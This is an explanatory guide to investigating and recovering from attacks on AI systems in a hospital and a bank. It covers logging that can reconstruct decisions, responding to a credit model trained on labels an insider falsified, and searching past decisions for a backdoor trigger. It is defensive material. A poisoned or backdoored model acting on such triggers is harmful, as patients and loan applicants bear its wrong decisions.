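The hospital is more likely to find this attacker if it investigates individual errors. Each time a radiologist finds an urgent abnormality that the classifier missed, staff can record the scanner, the software version and everyone who handled the image. Drift from a new scanner should affect many of its images, while an attack may affect only patients someone had a reason to target. Neither pattern is conclusive, so staff should preserve the evidence before retraining the model or resetting the system.

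### Logs that can reconstruct a decision

Investigators need to know what the component received, what it produced and what happened next. For each consequential decision, the log should contain:

- the input, its source and the time it arrived
- the versions of the model, instructions and settings
- any documents the model retrieved, in the versions it read
- the output and every tool call
- the result of each later check, including failures and overrides
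- the person who approved the action and the information on their screen
- the final action.

The log of a decision needs to include the output as well as the input, because a language model may not produce the same answer again. It also needs a copy of the patient record as it was at the time of the decision, rather than a link to the current record, because someone may have corrected or altered it since.

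CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. If the bank's document agent used a loan officer's account, investigators could not tell which of them had changed a phone number. The FDA recommends storing device logs securely away from the device, which makes it harder for an intruder to delete them. Neither recommendation is binding. The logs contain medical or financial records, so the organisation must restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

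### Recovery from a poisoned model

Suppose an insider falsified loan labels in March, the bank retrained its credit model on them in June, and an auditor found the falsification in November. The bank should first stop using the model in decisions and switch to its fallback procedure. It should save the model, training data and logs, then suspend the access that allowed the insider to falsify the labels. Retraining immediately might destroy evidence or include other false labels that nobody has found.

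Next, the bank needs a version it has reason to trust. The previous version, trained before March, never learned from the false labels, but it may contain an old vulnerability. In its advice on devices, the FDA warns that attackers can exploit a return to an earlier version. It recommends allowing one only when safety absolutely requires it, and suggests a specially signed authorisation for such exceptions. The bank could adopt this practice, test the previous version against current attacks, and limit that version's authority while training a replacement on data that staff have checked.

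Replacing the model doesn't correct its past decisions, so the bank has to review those made from June, when the poisoned model entered service, to November. It also has to find any other model trained on the false labels, and anyone who used the labels directly from March onward.

If investigators know the trigger, they can search the logs for applications that contain it. If they don't, they can rescore past applications with the trusted version and review the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 3% of 30,000 applications, reviewing those 900 cases at 20 minutes each would take 300 hours. Some disagreements will be ordinary differences between versions, and the two versions may agree on some wrong decisions, which this review would miss.

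The bank should therefore check a random sample of the other 29,100 decisions. If it finds no wrong decisions in a sample of 300, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 29,100, or roughly 290 decisions, are wrong.

Staff should first review the decisions whose harm they can still prevent. The bank should begin with approved loans it has not yet paid out. After a similar attack on the record summariser, the hospital should begin with patients still taking a drug whose prescription a false summary may have influenced. Staff also need to trace any false summaries that clinicians pasted into patient records, so that the replacement model doesn't repeat them.
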